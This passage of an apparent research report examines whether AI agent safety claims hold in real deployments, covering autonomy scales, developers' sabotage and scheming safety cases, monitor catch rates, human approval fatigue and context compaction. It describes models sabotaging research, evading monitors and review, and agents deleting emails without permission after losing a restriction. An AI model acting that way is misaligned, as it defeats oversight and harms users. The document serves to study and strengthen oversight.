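Whether autonomy levels can express those limits depends first on the scale. *You Shall Not Pass!* (Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues, 2026) uses a five-level scale adapted from Endsley and Kiris. At level 3 the AI may act, but the result takes effect only after a person signs off. The table gives a plausible level on each of five scales for a refund agent that reads a complaint, works out the amount and pays after an employee approves.

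| Scale | Likely level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | L4 | A person approves consequential actions. |
| Choudhuri and colleagues | L3 | The result takes effect only after sign-off. |
| Zheng and colleagues | A3 | The agent acts under human supervision. |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | A.3 | The agent does most of the work but needs input for critical decisions. |
| Hasan and colleagues | AL2 or AL3 | The level depends on whether the agent may split up and start tasks. |

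Experts may convert between scales differently. Staufer and colleagues, who include Feng, equate A.3 on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale with L2 on Feng's, whereas the refund agent fits L4 on Feng's. A provider must therefore name the scale as well as the number.

Agreement between assessors on the same scale has received little testing. Feng and colleagues report no such test for their levels, and Zheng and colleagues leave the question to future work. Cihon and colleagues do report Fleiss' kappa, a measure of how far raters agree beyond chance:

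κ = (*P* − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

*P* is the share of rating pairs that agree, and *P*ₑ is the share that would agree by chance. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. The three raters reached a κ of 0.64 overall, with 0.65 for human involvement, 0.60 for environment, 0.47 for observability and 0.30 for actions.

The low agreement score for actions is worrying because it concerns what the agent can do, but it may make the disagreement look larger than it was. Eight of the ten applications ended up in the same category for actions, so raters would often have agreed by chance. Estimating *P*ₑ from the final scores gives 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, so a κ of 0.30 would correspond to agreement in about 78% of pairs. With only ten applications, a few different judgments could change these figures considerably.

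More explicit rules might reduce such disagreement. Choudhuri and colleagues tied particular wording to particular levels, and used these rules to classify what 448 Microsoft developers had written about how much autonomy they would accept from AI. For instance, a response counted as level 3 if the developer required approval before the AI acted, and as level 4 if the developer only kept a veto. But these rules apply to written preferences, and an assessor of a deployed agent also has to find out what the agent can do.

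### What to add to a level

Defenders of autonomy levels give practical reasons. Zheng and colleagues note that legal and risk staff often take part in reviews, and that people may ignore a framework they find too complicated. Levels defined by who makes decisions also stay usable when the technology changes. Choudhuri and colleagues prefer a single scale because it lets them compare tasks as different as writing code and mentoring colleagues.

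Autonomy levels are also useful in simple rules. Liu and colleagues put every L5 agent in their highest risk tier, whatever its other scores. Under this rule, the calculator agent that runs unattended would get the same tier of controls as an agent with access to a company's bank account. A company may accept some unnecessary checks to get a quick first screening.

Using an autonomy level as the condition of a safety claim creates a more dangerous error. A provider might test an L4 agent that can only draft documents, then claim that its model is safe in agents up to L4. An integrator could give the model a payment tool, keep the same approval arrangement and remain within the stated level, even though the provider has no evidence that the model makes payments safely.

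Of the limits discussed in the previous section, Feng's levels directly address only approval steps, and then only in outline. Before a safety claim can rest on "L4", the provider has to add at least the following:

- the scale, the task and the phase of use to which the level applies;
- which actions need approval, and that a person gives it;
- the agent's tools, permissions, credentials and network access, including which actions it cannot undo;
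- how long it runs, what it remembers and how many agents take part;
- what stops the agent when the deployment no longer meets these conditions.

The provider could specify autonomy level L4 for an email agent that answers customers from one mailbox, with read access to the product catalogue and no other tools. The mail server would hold every outgoing message until a named employee releases it. One agent would handle each request, delete its notes afterwards and stop after 200 actions. If someone turned off the hold, the scaffold would stop the agent. An integrator could test each condition without knowing what L4 means.

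## What do developers' published safety arguments assume about deployment?

Developers now publish long arguments that their most capable models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. They describe in some detail how they deploy the model themselves, but rely mostly on predictions for everyone else's deployments. An integrator will find few limits in these documents as specific as "stop after 200 actions", and often can't tell whether the claim covers its own agent.

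### How Anthropic's argument depends on human review

Anthropic's February 2026 *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 covers harm that the model causes through its own actions and leaves out deliberate misuse by people. Sabotage here means that a model with powerful access inside an organisation tampers with the organisation's systems or decisions in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely, for example by altering the results of safety research. Anthropic rates the risk as "very low but not negligible".

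Anthropic says the likelihood of serious harm depends on how models are deployed, and describes two extremes. It considers serious harm very unlikely if models can't reliably carry out complex technical tasks and people heavily review all their work. It considers the harm "highly plausible" if models routinely do major technical work with very little oversight, as senior employees do, with the exact likelihood depending on the models' goals and on monitoring. Opus 4.6 was between these extremes. It could do many tasks that take a specialist hours, though not fully reliably, and Anthropic ran it both with and without a human operator.

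Much of Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6 argues that the model has no dangerous goals that it pursues consistently. Anthropic admits that its case for ruling out dangerous behaviour that appears only in unusual situations is weaker, because it depends on which situations were tested. To limit the remaining risk, Anthropic relies on safeguards, most of which exist only inside the company.

Human review is one such assumption. At Anthropic, a person must review code before it enters a shared codebase. Checks before that point are weaker. Claude Code usually shows an employee any command that isn't on that employee's list of allowed commands, but Anthropic found that even simple attempts to make a command look relevant could get it past this review. People become less careful because nearly all the commands are harmless. Most users also let the agent change code and run simple commands without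 asking.

A second model looks for signs of sabotage. For more than 90% of employees, it checks at least 10% of the agent's code edits and commands, and in a pilot test it caught 91% of 187 simulated attacks. Suppose the monitor checks one harmful attempt in ten and catches 91% of those it checks. The probability that it catches at least one of *n* separate attempts is

1 − (1 − 0.10 × 0.91)ⁿ

which is 9% for one attempt, 61% for ten and 94% for thirty. This is a simplification. The monitor also reads the actions that led up to the one it checks, which helps, but Anthropic did not test the monitoring system from end to end. The calculation still shows why Anthropic can tolerate a monitor that misses most individual attempts. It expects many forms of sabotage to take repeated attempts, and says that a handful of clear detections could lead it to restrict or modify the model. For an integrator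 with no such monitor, the probability is zero however many attempts the agent makes.

The report also makes an unstated assumption about memory and run length. If something in one session triggered dangerous behaviour, Anthropic thinks the agent would be very unlikely to have enough access to cause a catastrophe within a single context window, which is the amount of text a model can process at once. To continue beyond that window, the agent would have to pass its plan to other sessions through code, messages or other plain text that employees or monitors might read. Anthropic expects most catastrophes to take at least a few days to become irreversible, which leaves time to intervene. It limits this argument to deployments with similar safeguards. An integrator loses much of this protection if it gives an agent notes that nobody else reads and lets it work for weeks.

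### Predictions about outside organisations

Anthropic describes eight pathways from sabotage to catastrophe. Six involve sabotage of its own systems and research, such as hidden flaws in its code or poisoned training data for later models. The other two are sabotage of research at rival AI developers and manipulation of decisions in major governments. Anthropic concentrates on its own use because it expects to be among the first to give its models the most powerful access. This focus is reasonable for the catastrophes it has in mind, but the most detailed part of the argument therefore describes a deployment that no customer has.

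Anthropic says it knows less about how others use the model. It expects substantial use by the public, major governments and large technology companies, including some rival AI developers. It does not monitor these deployments specifically for sabotage, apart from the ordinary channels through which users and researchers can report odd behaviour.

Anthropic's argument about rival developers relies on the model's apparent lack of harmful goals, the chance that the rival's staff will notice suspicious actions, and terms of service that forbid using Claude to build competing frontier models. Anthropic considers the terms a weak safeguard, partly because privacy limits how far it can enforce them, but thinks they would probably prevent large, long-running deployments for that purpose. It adds that governments tend to adopt new technology cautiously and would typically give the model less access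 than Anthropic does.

These assumptions are predictions about integrators, and no integrator has agreed to act as predicted. In the contract notation, A, the assumption, is what Anthropic expects its customers to do. The prediction that governments will be cautious may hold for most ministries, but it doesn't specify what access a ministry should withhold.

One of the predictions is an explicit condition. Near the end of the report, Anthropic lists claims whose failure would put its conclusion in doubt, including that no major government relies on Claude so heavily that the model could strongly influence high-stakes decisions. Anthropic would reconsider if it gained credible evidence that any language model had such a role in a government where Claude is deployed. But it says it has limited visibility into government use, so the condition could fail long before Anthropic found out.

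Another condition is that at least 25 technical staff should have meaningful visibility into a new model's behaviour if one of the eight pathways clearly applies to its deployment. An integrator could check this, although Anthropic wrote the list to decide when its own report needs revision, not to instruct customers.

### METR's review

METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, read an unredacted version of Anthropic's sabotage risk report and asked the company more than two dozen questions. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. A nondisclosure agreement allowed Anthropic to veto publication of the review, a power METR hopes to remove in future, but the published version still includes several serious objections.

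METR also wanted a condition that no major AI developer other than Anthropic uses Claude at scale in a way that could give the model more opportunities for sabotage than it has at Anthropic. According to METR, Anthropic's (2025) pilot report for Claude Opus 4 included such a condition. If a rival laboratory let Claude run most of its safety experiments and reviewed few of the results, the model Anthropic tested would be working without Anthropic's reviewers and monitors. METR thinks such use would substantially weaken the case that sabotage at rival developers is unlikely. METR withdrew some of its objections after Anthropic revised the report in March, but not this one.

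METR withdrew an objection about how dangerous behaviour might spread between agents. It had accepted that someone at Anthropic would probably notice harmful instructions passing between hundreds of sessions. But it had seen no comparable argument for agents elsewhere, whose instructions might eventually reach Anthropic's own systems.

Limits on deployment matter less if a model is not capable enough to cause much harm, but METR found the evidence for this weak. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. In their final answers, none thought that three months of improvements to scaffolding and tools could enable the model to replace an entry-level researcher. However, five had first answered that this was likely or already possible, and changed their answers only after a follow-up. METR was concerned that the follow-up might have pressured them. The survey question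 also makes an assumption about deployment, because it allows for only three months of better tools. The employees did not assess what the model could do if an integrator built a much stronger scaffold a year later.

METR also says it was more confident because the public had already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. This is useful because the report otherwise lacks evidence about outside deployments. But the evidence reflects how much authority integrators gave the model in those weeks, and it becomes less relevant as they give it more.

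### From "very low" to "low"

In April 2026 Anthropic gave a small group of customers access to a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) omits risk pathways that involve use outside the company, on the grounds that the limited release had reduced those risks. Anthropic can enforce this limit because it decides who gets access. But limiting the number of customers does not limit what each of them connects to the model, and the omission would no longer be justified if Anthropic released the model to everyone.

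Inside Anthropic, limits on authority had become less useful. The company used Mythos Preview more autonomously than any earlier model. The model could not manage access controls, but it had the opportunity to take most of the actions in the six remaining pathways. Anthropic therefore wrote that it "cannot rely solely on limited affordances" to rule out any of them. It instead based its argument on how likely the model was to attempt harm and how likely monitoring and security were to stop it. Anthropic also judged that Mythos Preview was better than earlier models at getting around restrictions. It rated the overall risk as very low, but higher than for earlier models.

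The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Anthropic published a new Risk Report on 14 August, covering the period to 15 July, and raised its rating for catastrophic harm caused by misalignment from "very low" to "low". In its later account of Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic attributes the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. The stated reason concerns how models behaved in tests, not how customers deploy them.

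Anthropic also had less confidence in its assessment of a stronger internal model, Model 2. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic's most concrete tests no longer registered increases in capability. A developer that can't measure a model's capabilities has more reason to specify its permissions.

The August report again includes the two pathways through outside organisations. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model in the Anthropic* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, explains how Anthropic treats internal and outside use. For most threats from internal use, Anthropic argues that a misaligned model would probably make several attempts, that many would occur where monitors could see them, and that staff would detect at least one and respond. The calculation above is based on this reasoning. For outside use, Anthropic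 argues that the risk is lower because the volume is lower and the use more conservative.

Neither feature of outside use restricts any particular integrator, so one company could give an agent control of all its servers even if customers are cautious on average. The argument would also weaken if customers used the model more, even if neither Anthropic nor the model changed.

Assumptions about a developer's own deployments can also be wrong. Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* lists filters that block help with biological weapons among its safeguards. According to the headline of an article in The Next Web, Anthropic later disclosed that it had run 133 million contractor chats without these filters.

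### What is "the model" in Google DeepMind's safety case?

Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro is unable to cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. An argument from inability seems to need fewer assumptions about deployment than an argument from human review. Its structure is short:

1. To cause severe harm in a given deployment, a misaligned model needs both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, an understanding of its own circumstances.
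2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.
3. Therefore it cannot cause severe harm by scheming in that deployment.

DeepMind supported the second step with tests of the model. The first step depends on the deployment, because an agent needs stealth only if someone is checking its work.

Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) examined the argument in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months. The authors came from the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce, City St George's in London and SaferAI. They used Assurance 2.0, a method for building and examining safety cases that co-author Robin Bloomfield helped develop.

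The reviewers first read the case separately and listed their concerns. They then checked its scope and logic, modeled the system, and worked out how it could cause harm. Finally, they searched for evidence against each step and built counterarguments. DeepMind clarified the intent of its main claim before they started and had a chance to comment on a draft, but was otherwise little involved.

They found that the case did not say what the assured "model" was. It could be the language model alone or also include the scaffold, long-term memory, tools and protective filters. If DeepMind tested a model without long-term memory, an agent that keeps notes between sessions might be better at carrying out a hidden plan than the tested model. If "the model" includes memory and tools, the case needs to say which ones.

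Barrett and colleagues found the deployment environment just as unclear. DeepMind said the case applied to "internal deployment", but did not fully describe which teams would use the model, for what, or under what oversight. The reviewers could not tell whether this meant DeepMind alone or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and products such as Android, Chrome and Gmail. The scope matters because a model that can change software on billions of phones has far more authority than one that helps a single research team.

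The reviewers also challenged the first step of the argument with historical cases. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows systems. In 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes and cost over $460 million. The reviewers attributed both incidents, neither of which required stealth, to access to a privileged pathway and the failure of ordinary controls.

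Both cases were accidents, while DeepMind's argument concerns deliberate scheming. But a control that lets through an accidentally damaging update would probably also let through the same update if an agent made it on purpose. DeepMind had not defined severe harm, so the reviewers set their own threshold, which included losses above $1 billion. Knight Capital's loss was below that amount, while the CrowdStrike case caused estimated losses of $2 billion or more in the UK alone.

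The reviewers could not determine whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment or published it only as research. They praised it as unusually explicit about its structure and some of its weaknesses. This explicitness allowed outsiders to notice that the description of the system was missing.

### Limits on access, and agents with no published tests

A developer can also restrict who may use a capability. Axios reported in August that OpenAI was slowing the release of its model Astra because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. Axios later reported that OpenAI, as it prepared to release the model in September, restricted the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers (*OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026). OpenAI can enforce this limit because it decides which accounts get the capability. But an approved tester could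 connect the model to either a test network or a live one, so a claim about safe use by approved testers would also need conditions on tools and network access.

Developers publish few safety documents for finished agents, as opposed to the underlying models, so an integrator often has no agent-level document to check for those conditions. Staufer and colleagues found no published results from internal safety testing for 25 of the 30 agents in their AI Agent Index. Some of those agents may have been tested privately, but customers still can't compare their own settings with the ones used in the tests.

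### The limits in each argument

The table shows how three of these safety arguments treat five deployment limits, with separate rows for internal and external use of Opus 4.6. "Stated" means the developer describes the arrangement, even if it applies to only some agents. "Implied" means the argument depends on a limit the developer doesn't spell out. For DeepMind, "absent" is based on Barrett and colleagues' finding that the case doesn't describe the system's parts.

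| Document and deployment | Tools | Approval | Network | Memory | Run length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Opus 4.6, inside Anthropic | Stated: coding agents with a command line | Stated: a person reviews shared code | Stated: some agents reach only approved websites | Implied: plans rarely spread between sessions unnoticed | Implied: one session is too short for a catastrophe |
| Anthropic, Opus 4.6, outside organisations | Implied: governments grant limited access | Implied: operators notice suspicious actions | Absent | Absent | Implied: terms of service deter long projects on rival models |
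| Anthropic, Mythos Preview, inside Anthropic | Stated: broad access, but no control over permissions | Stated: some work has little human involvement | Implied: some agents run in closed-off environments | Implied: complex plans are hard to spread | Implied: complex plans are hard to spread |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro, internal deployment | Absent | Implied: oversight like that of human employees | Absent | Absent | Absent |

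Most of the "stated" entries describe what Anthropic does with its own agents. To turn them into deployment conditions, Anthropic would have to say which arrangements an integrator must copy and how much the rating would change without them. The second row, which matters most to an integrator, contains no stated limits.

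## How much authority do people give agents, and how well do they check them?

Anthropic expects outside organisations to deploy its models more conservatively than it does itself, and its safety argument relies on that. The available data partly support this expectation. Most actions that agents take through Anthropic's public interface look minor, and a person seems to be involved in most of them. But people give an agent more freedom as they get used to it, and in experiments they approve many actions that an approval step should stop.

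### What Anthropic can see of its customers' agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses two sources of data. One is a random sample of 998,481 tool calls on the company's public API, which customers' software uses to send requests to its models. A tool call is a single use of a tool, such as a search or a file edit. The other is Claude Code, where Anthropic can follow whole sessions because it runs the product. Claude classified the records because privacy rules prevented staff from reading most of them.

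At the time of the study, Claude Code's default setting required the user to approve each action. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20% of them, compared with over 40% among people with around 750 sessions. Some of this increase may come from users who never liked the default and eventually found the setting. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. A turn lasts from when the agent starts work until it stops.

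On Anthropic's API, a person was involved to some degree in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in 67% of calls on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. Across all tasks, 80% of calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval, and 73% appeared to have a person in the loop. About 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible.

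These percentages could be too high or too low. When Anthropic checked a sample by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it reported that no person was involved, but it sometimes reported a person where there was none. Anthropic therefore treats its figures for human involvement as upper bounds on what the records show. However, Anthropic sees only single API calls, which it can't reliably link into sessions, and it doesn't see the integrator's own checks. If a bank holds an agent's payment until an employee releases it, the call that requested the payment may look unsupervised. Anthropic also can't tell whether an agent that trades cryptocurrency is placing real orders or running in a simulation.

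The 0.8%, about 8,000 actions in the sample, is a share of calls and can differ greatly from the share of deployments. Suppose there is one coding run with 500 file edits and ten customer-service runs of five calls each, and each customer-service run ends with an email to a customer. The emails are the only irreversible calls, so they make up 1.8% of the 550 calls but occur in 10 of the 11 runs. Software engineering made up nearly half of the sample and no other field more than a few per cent, so an integrator building a finance agent can learn little from these averages about agents like its own.

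### What people connect agents to

In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026), of the UK government's AI Security Institute, studied tools rather than tool calls. Stein collected 177,436 tools that developers had published by February 2026 for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to other software. A language model sorted the tools by what they let an agent do.

Tools that change something, for example by editing files or sending email, rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. General-purpose tools, which can control a web browser or run any program, rose from 41% to 50%. As with the command line, if a list of permitted tools includes one of these, readers can infer little from the list about what the agent can do. Stein also found that the number of published packages that can make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in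 February 2026.

A download doesn't show that anyone used the tool, let alone which permissions they gave it. Stein had download figures for about a fifth of the packages and had to count each download as one use of every tool inside. The data also leave out tools that companies build for themselves, and they probably overrepresent developers who are experimenting. Agents in regular use may be more restricted. In a survey of practitioners that Stein cites, 68% of deployers restricted their agents, typically to ten steps or fewer before a person intervened.

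Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active Claude Code command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. About 5% allowed every command. Another 43% allowed interpreters such as Python, which Anthropic considers nearly equivalent because an agent can write a Python program to do anything the shell could. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks. A provider that assumes the user approves each command would be wrong about many of these sessions, even though the approval feature is present in all of them.

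### What a 97% approval rate means

When Claude Code asks for permission, users approve 97% of the prompts, according to Anthropic. Anthropic's earlier engineering post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave the figure as 93%. Anthropic thinks the 97% rate suggests that many people click without reading, though it accepts that most of the commands are probably safe.

The approval rate alone isn't enough to judge how well people check an agent. Suppose a person must approve every payment in the earlier example of an agent that pays invoices, and 2 payments in 1,000 are harmful. A perfect reviewer would approve 99.8% of payments, while a reviewer who never looks would approve 100%.

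The useful number is the catch rate, the share of harmful payments that the reviewer stops. With *N* payments, a harmful share *h* and a catch rate *c*, the number of harmful payments that get through is

*N* × *h* × (1 − *c*)

If 0.2% of 10,000 payments are harmful, a reviewer who catches 90% of the harmful ones lets through 2, and one who catches 50% lets through 10. If neither ever rejects a good payment, their approval rates are 99.82% and 99.90%, a difference the company would have trouble noticing in a log of approvals. Measuring the catch rate requires knowing which payments were harmful, and the simplest way to know is to plant some harmful ones.

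### How many planted errors do people catch?

Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to use Claude Code in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Of the 1,053, 143 (13.6%) refused the command.

That figure is very low, and there are reasons to think a careful employee would do better. The testers had none of their own code at stake, and they may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. Anthropic also published the result to support a product change that removes most approval prompts. But the sample is large, and company employees who click through prompts on a system they don't own could easily behave like these testers.

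People did better in a study with fewer prompts and more actions worth refusing. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant proposed 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 people who approved or refused each action individually blocked 59.6% of the actions that went too far.

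Thirty of the 34 people approved an unrequested phone call to the airport to confirm a flight, 12 let the assistant read private messages, and 7 let it announce publicly that they were travelling. Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes, since a person can be glad of a phone call they didn't ask for. But if people approve extras because they look helpful, an approval step is weak support for a claim that an agent stays within its assigned task. OpenAI describes an invoice agent that renews a subscription, committing the company to a new contract, and that renewal would look helpful too.

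Both studies asked people to judge an action before it happened. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people catch errors in finished work. Thirty-six people who knew at least basic Python completed programming tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks didn't detect. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants found and fixed the defect in 28 of 71 tasks (39%).

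Participants were also poor judges of their own checking. In 34 of the 43 tasks with a missed defect (79%), they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. An integrator therefore can't judge how well an approval step works by asking the approvers. Time spent was a better guide, because participants averaged 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others.

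The table applies each catch rate to the 20 harmful payments in the invoice example.

| Study | Reviewers | What they had to catch | Caught | Harmful payments that would get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | One dangerous command among routine prompts | 13.6% | 17 |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 people with basic Python or better | A hidden defect in finished code | 39% | 12 |
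| Yan | 34 people from outside the software industry | Seven actions that nobody had requested | 59.6% | 8 |

The last column is only an illustration, because none of these people were reviewing invoices. It may also be too optimistic. In Yan's study, more than one prompt in three should have been refused, but an invoice reviewer would see one harmful payment in 500 and have much less reason to stay alert.

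### Fatigue, volume and unclear prompts

People seem to refuse fewer dangerous commands after they have seen many prompts. In Anthropic's experiment, testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. At the lower rate, 19 of the 20 harmful payments would go through. Anthropic reports elsewhere that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, so 50 prompts is not many for a regular user.

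A clear warning helps people catch an agent's mistakes, but perhaps not for long. Dissanayake and colleagues included tasks in which the agent's code visibly failed its checks. Participants resolved a hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came in the task right after such a failure, but in 1 of 11 when one task with correct code came in between. The samples were small and the tasks differed in difficulty, although the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for difficulty.

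Better checking also takes time that few companies would pay for. Yan's participants spent 142 seconds on 18 decisions, or about 8 seconds each. At that speed, reviewing 10,000 payments would take about 22 hours. At five minutes each, enough to compare the invoice with the purchase order and perhaps call the supplier, it would take 833 hours.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents that damaged or mishandled users' files, and finds that gaps in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of approval prompts per session. In 31, the prompt didn't show what the command would do, so even an attentive user could miss the risk. For instance, a prompt to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains. The reports can't show how often approval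 works, because people rarely file a report when it does.

Yan found no sign that fewer prompts led to better decisions. In a second group, software handled the safe actions and showed people only ten prompts, including all seven unrequested actions. This group blocked 53.9% of the unrequested actions, slightly fewer than the people who saw all 18 prompts. A third group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Yan recruited some of the third group separately, so the comparison is not fully randomised. Eighteen prompts would be a light day of agent use, so fatigue can't explain much of the result. People may consider whether an action seems useful but forget to check whether it belongs to the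 task.

Scaffolds that learn from past approvals could make this worse. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle agents' permissions, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. A scaffold that treats a tired user's tenth "yes" as standing permission gives the agent authority that nobody decided to grant.

### Can watching and interrupting replace approval?

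Anthropic argues that people can oversee an agent well without approving each action, if they can step in when it matters. It advises regulators against requiring approval of every action, because this adds friction and may not make anyone safer. In its reply to NIST, Anthropic proposed that people instead set the agent's direction and review its results. Anthropic sells agents and profits when they run longer, but the experiments above give its argument some support.

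Anthropic cites its experienced users as evidence that people do step in, since they interrupt more often even though they also approve actions automatically more often. It adds that Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Among Anthropic's own staff, average interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

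None of these figures measures harm prevented. People most often interrupted Claude to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and next most often because it was slow or excessive (17%). Corrections may well prevent damage, but Anthropic doesn't report how often. Another, more mundane explanation for the rise in interruptions is that people who have turned off approval prompts have no other way to stop the agent, whereas those who approve each step can refuse the next one.

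Anthropic suggests that experienced users may have sharper instincts about when to intervene, but Dissanayake and colleagues found no link between experience with agents and success at catching hidden defects. Skill in Python did help. Beginners resolved 17% of the defects and advanced programmers resolved 57%, though the groups had only six and seven people. If this holds more widely, an integrator should choose reviewers who know the subject, even if they have rarely used an agent.

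People also find it hard to catch an agent's errors while supervising it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 participants, of an agent that uses a web browser. In the first, participants supervised three tasks at once. Ten of twelve attempts at one task, working out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes, ended with a wrong answer. One participant believed the agent's log when it listed three items in a food order, although the agent had added only two. For the third study, the researchers built a display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster with it, but their overall accuracy hardly improved, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right.

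A person watching an agent can prevent an irreversible action only by stopping it in time. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that an agent that asks after such an action only notifies the person and gives them no control. A programmer watching a coding agent can stop it and restore the earlier version of a file. But a bank transfer may take less than a second, so an employee watching an agent that pays invoices can stop a bad payment only if the bank holds payments before sending them. A review at the end of the day happens even later. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people need to oversee an agent while it works because checking only its outputs misses too many of its errors.

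The best evidence for replacing routine approval comes from software that checks each action before it runs. Claude Code's auto mode, the default for new sessions on individual and team plans since August 2026, uses a second model for this. The second model reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision. In Anthropic's experiment, it blocked 89% of the 1,053 dangerous commands, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers refused only 6 of the commands it missed, so adding their reviews would have raised the total blocked only to 943, or 89.6%.

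The software does worse on real cases. Anthropic found that the checking model missed about nine (17%) of 52 actions in which Claude had overstepped its instructions during actual work. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. Anthropic says auto mode is no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure, and that switching to it is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully checks every action.

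People seem more willing to reject a whole plan than a single action. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They may reject a plan because they'd prefer another design, so the rejection rate isn't a measure of safety, but it suggests that they read the plans.

This supports reserving human approval for a few important decisions, as the invoice agent does by requiring it only for new payees. Suppose 300 of the 10,000 payments go to new payees, including 15 of the 20 harmful ones. A reviewer with time to check those 300 properly might catch 90% of the 15 and miss one or two. The other five harmful payments go to known suppliers without review, so six or seven get through in total, compared with 10 when someone reviews all 10,000 and catches half. If software also caught 89% of the harmful payments to known suppliers,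 the total would fall to about two, the same as for the reviewer who catches 90% of all harmful payments. But nobody in these studies measured a catch rate on invoices, for people or for software, so a provider whose claim depends on either would need the integrator to measure it.

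## Do safety claims hold when memory persists and runs last for days?

A safety claim based on short tests doesn't automatically hold for runs that last several days. On a long run, the agent can't work from its whole history at once, so it relies on summaries and notes, which can lose the instructions the claim depends on. The agent may then no longer have the user's request, even though reviewers and checking software judge its actions against that request.

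### How an agent keeps going for days

A model's context window holds a limited number of tokens (words or pieces of words). In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) tested models with windows of 400,000 to about a million tokens. Long coding tasks can fill windows of this size because every instruction, file and tool result takes up space.

Most scaffolds free up space in the context window through compaction. *Slipstream* (2026) describes how the agent pauses while a model summarizes the work so far, then resumes with the summary in place of the original text. Usually the model that does the work also writes the summary. Salle and colleagues say compaction usually starts when the window is 90–95% full, but *Slipstream* reports that many systems compact well before then because models become less accurate as the text grows.

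*Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out that once a compaction discards something, it no longer reaches the model for the rest of the session. A long run may go through many compactions. When Salle and colleagues set compaction to trigger at 160,000 tokens, OpenAI's models compacted their context 15 to 28 times per run on average, and each later summary drew on an earlier one.

Unlike compaction, which keeps one session going, persistent memory carries information into later sessions. The agent may write notes to a file that it reads at the start of the next session. The scaffold may also store past records, search them for entries that seem relevant, and copy those into the context window. For example, an agent that spends a week moving a customer database could end each session by noting which tables it has moved. It starts the next session with an empty context window, reads the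 note and carries on. If the note doesn't say that the billing table is off limits, the agent has no way to know that in the new session.

### Instructions that drop out of the summary

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave an agent tools to list, read and delete emails. They asked it to suggest which emails to delete, but not to delete any until told. Once the history passed 100,000 tokens, the scaffold compacted it, and the agent received a scripted message such as "continue", which did not authorise any deletions.

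In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted an email before compaction, but in 30 of them it deleted emails without permission afterwards. It did so in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary had lost the user's restriction (37%) and in 2 of the 25 where the summary had kept it (8%). A provider that tested this agent only on inboxes too small to trigger compaction would have seen no unauthorized deletions.

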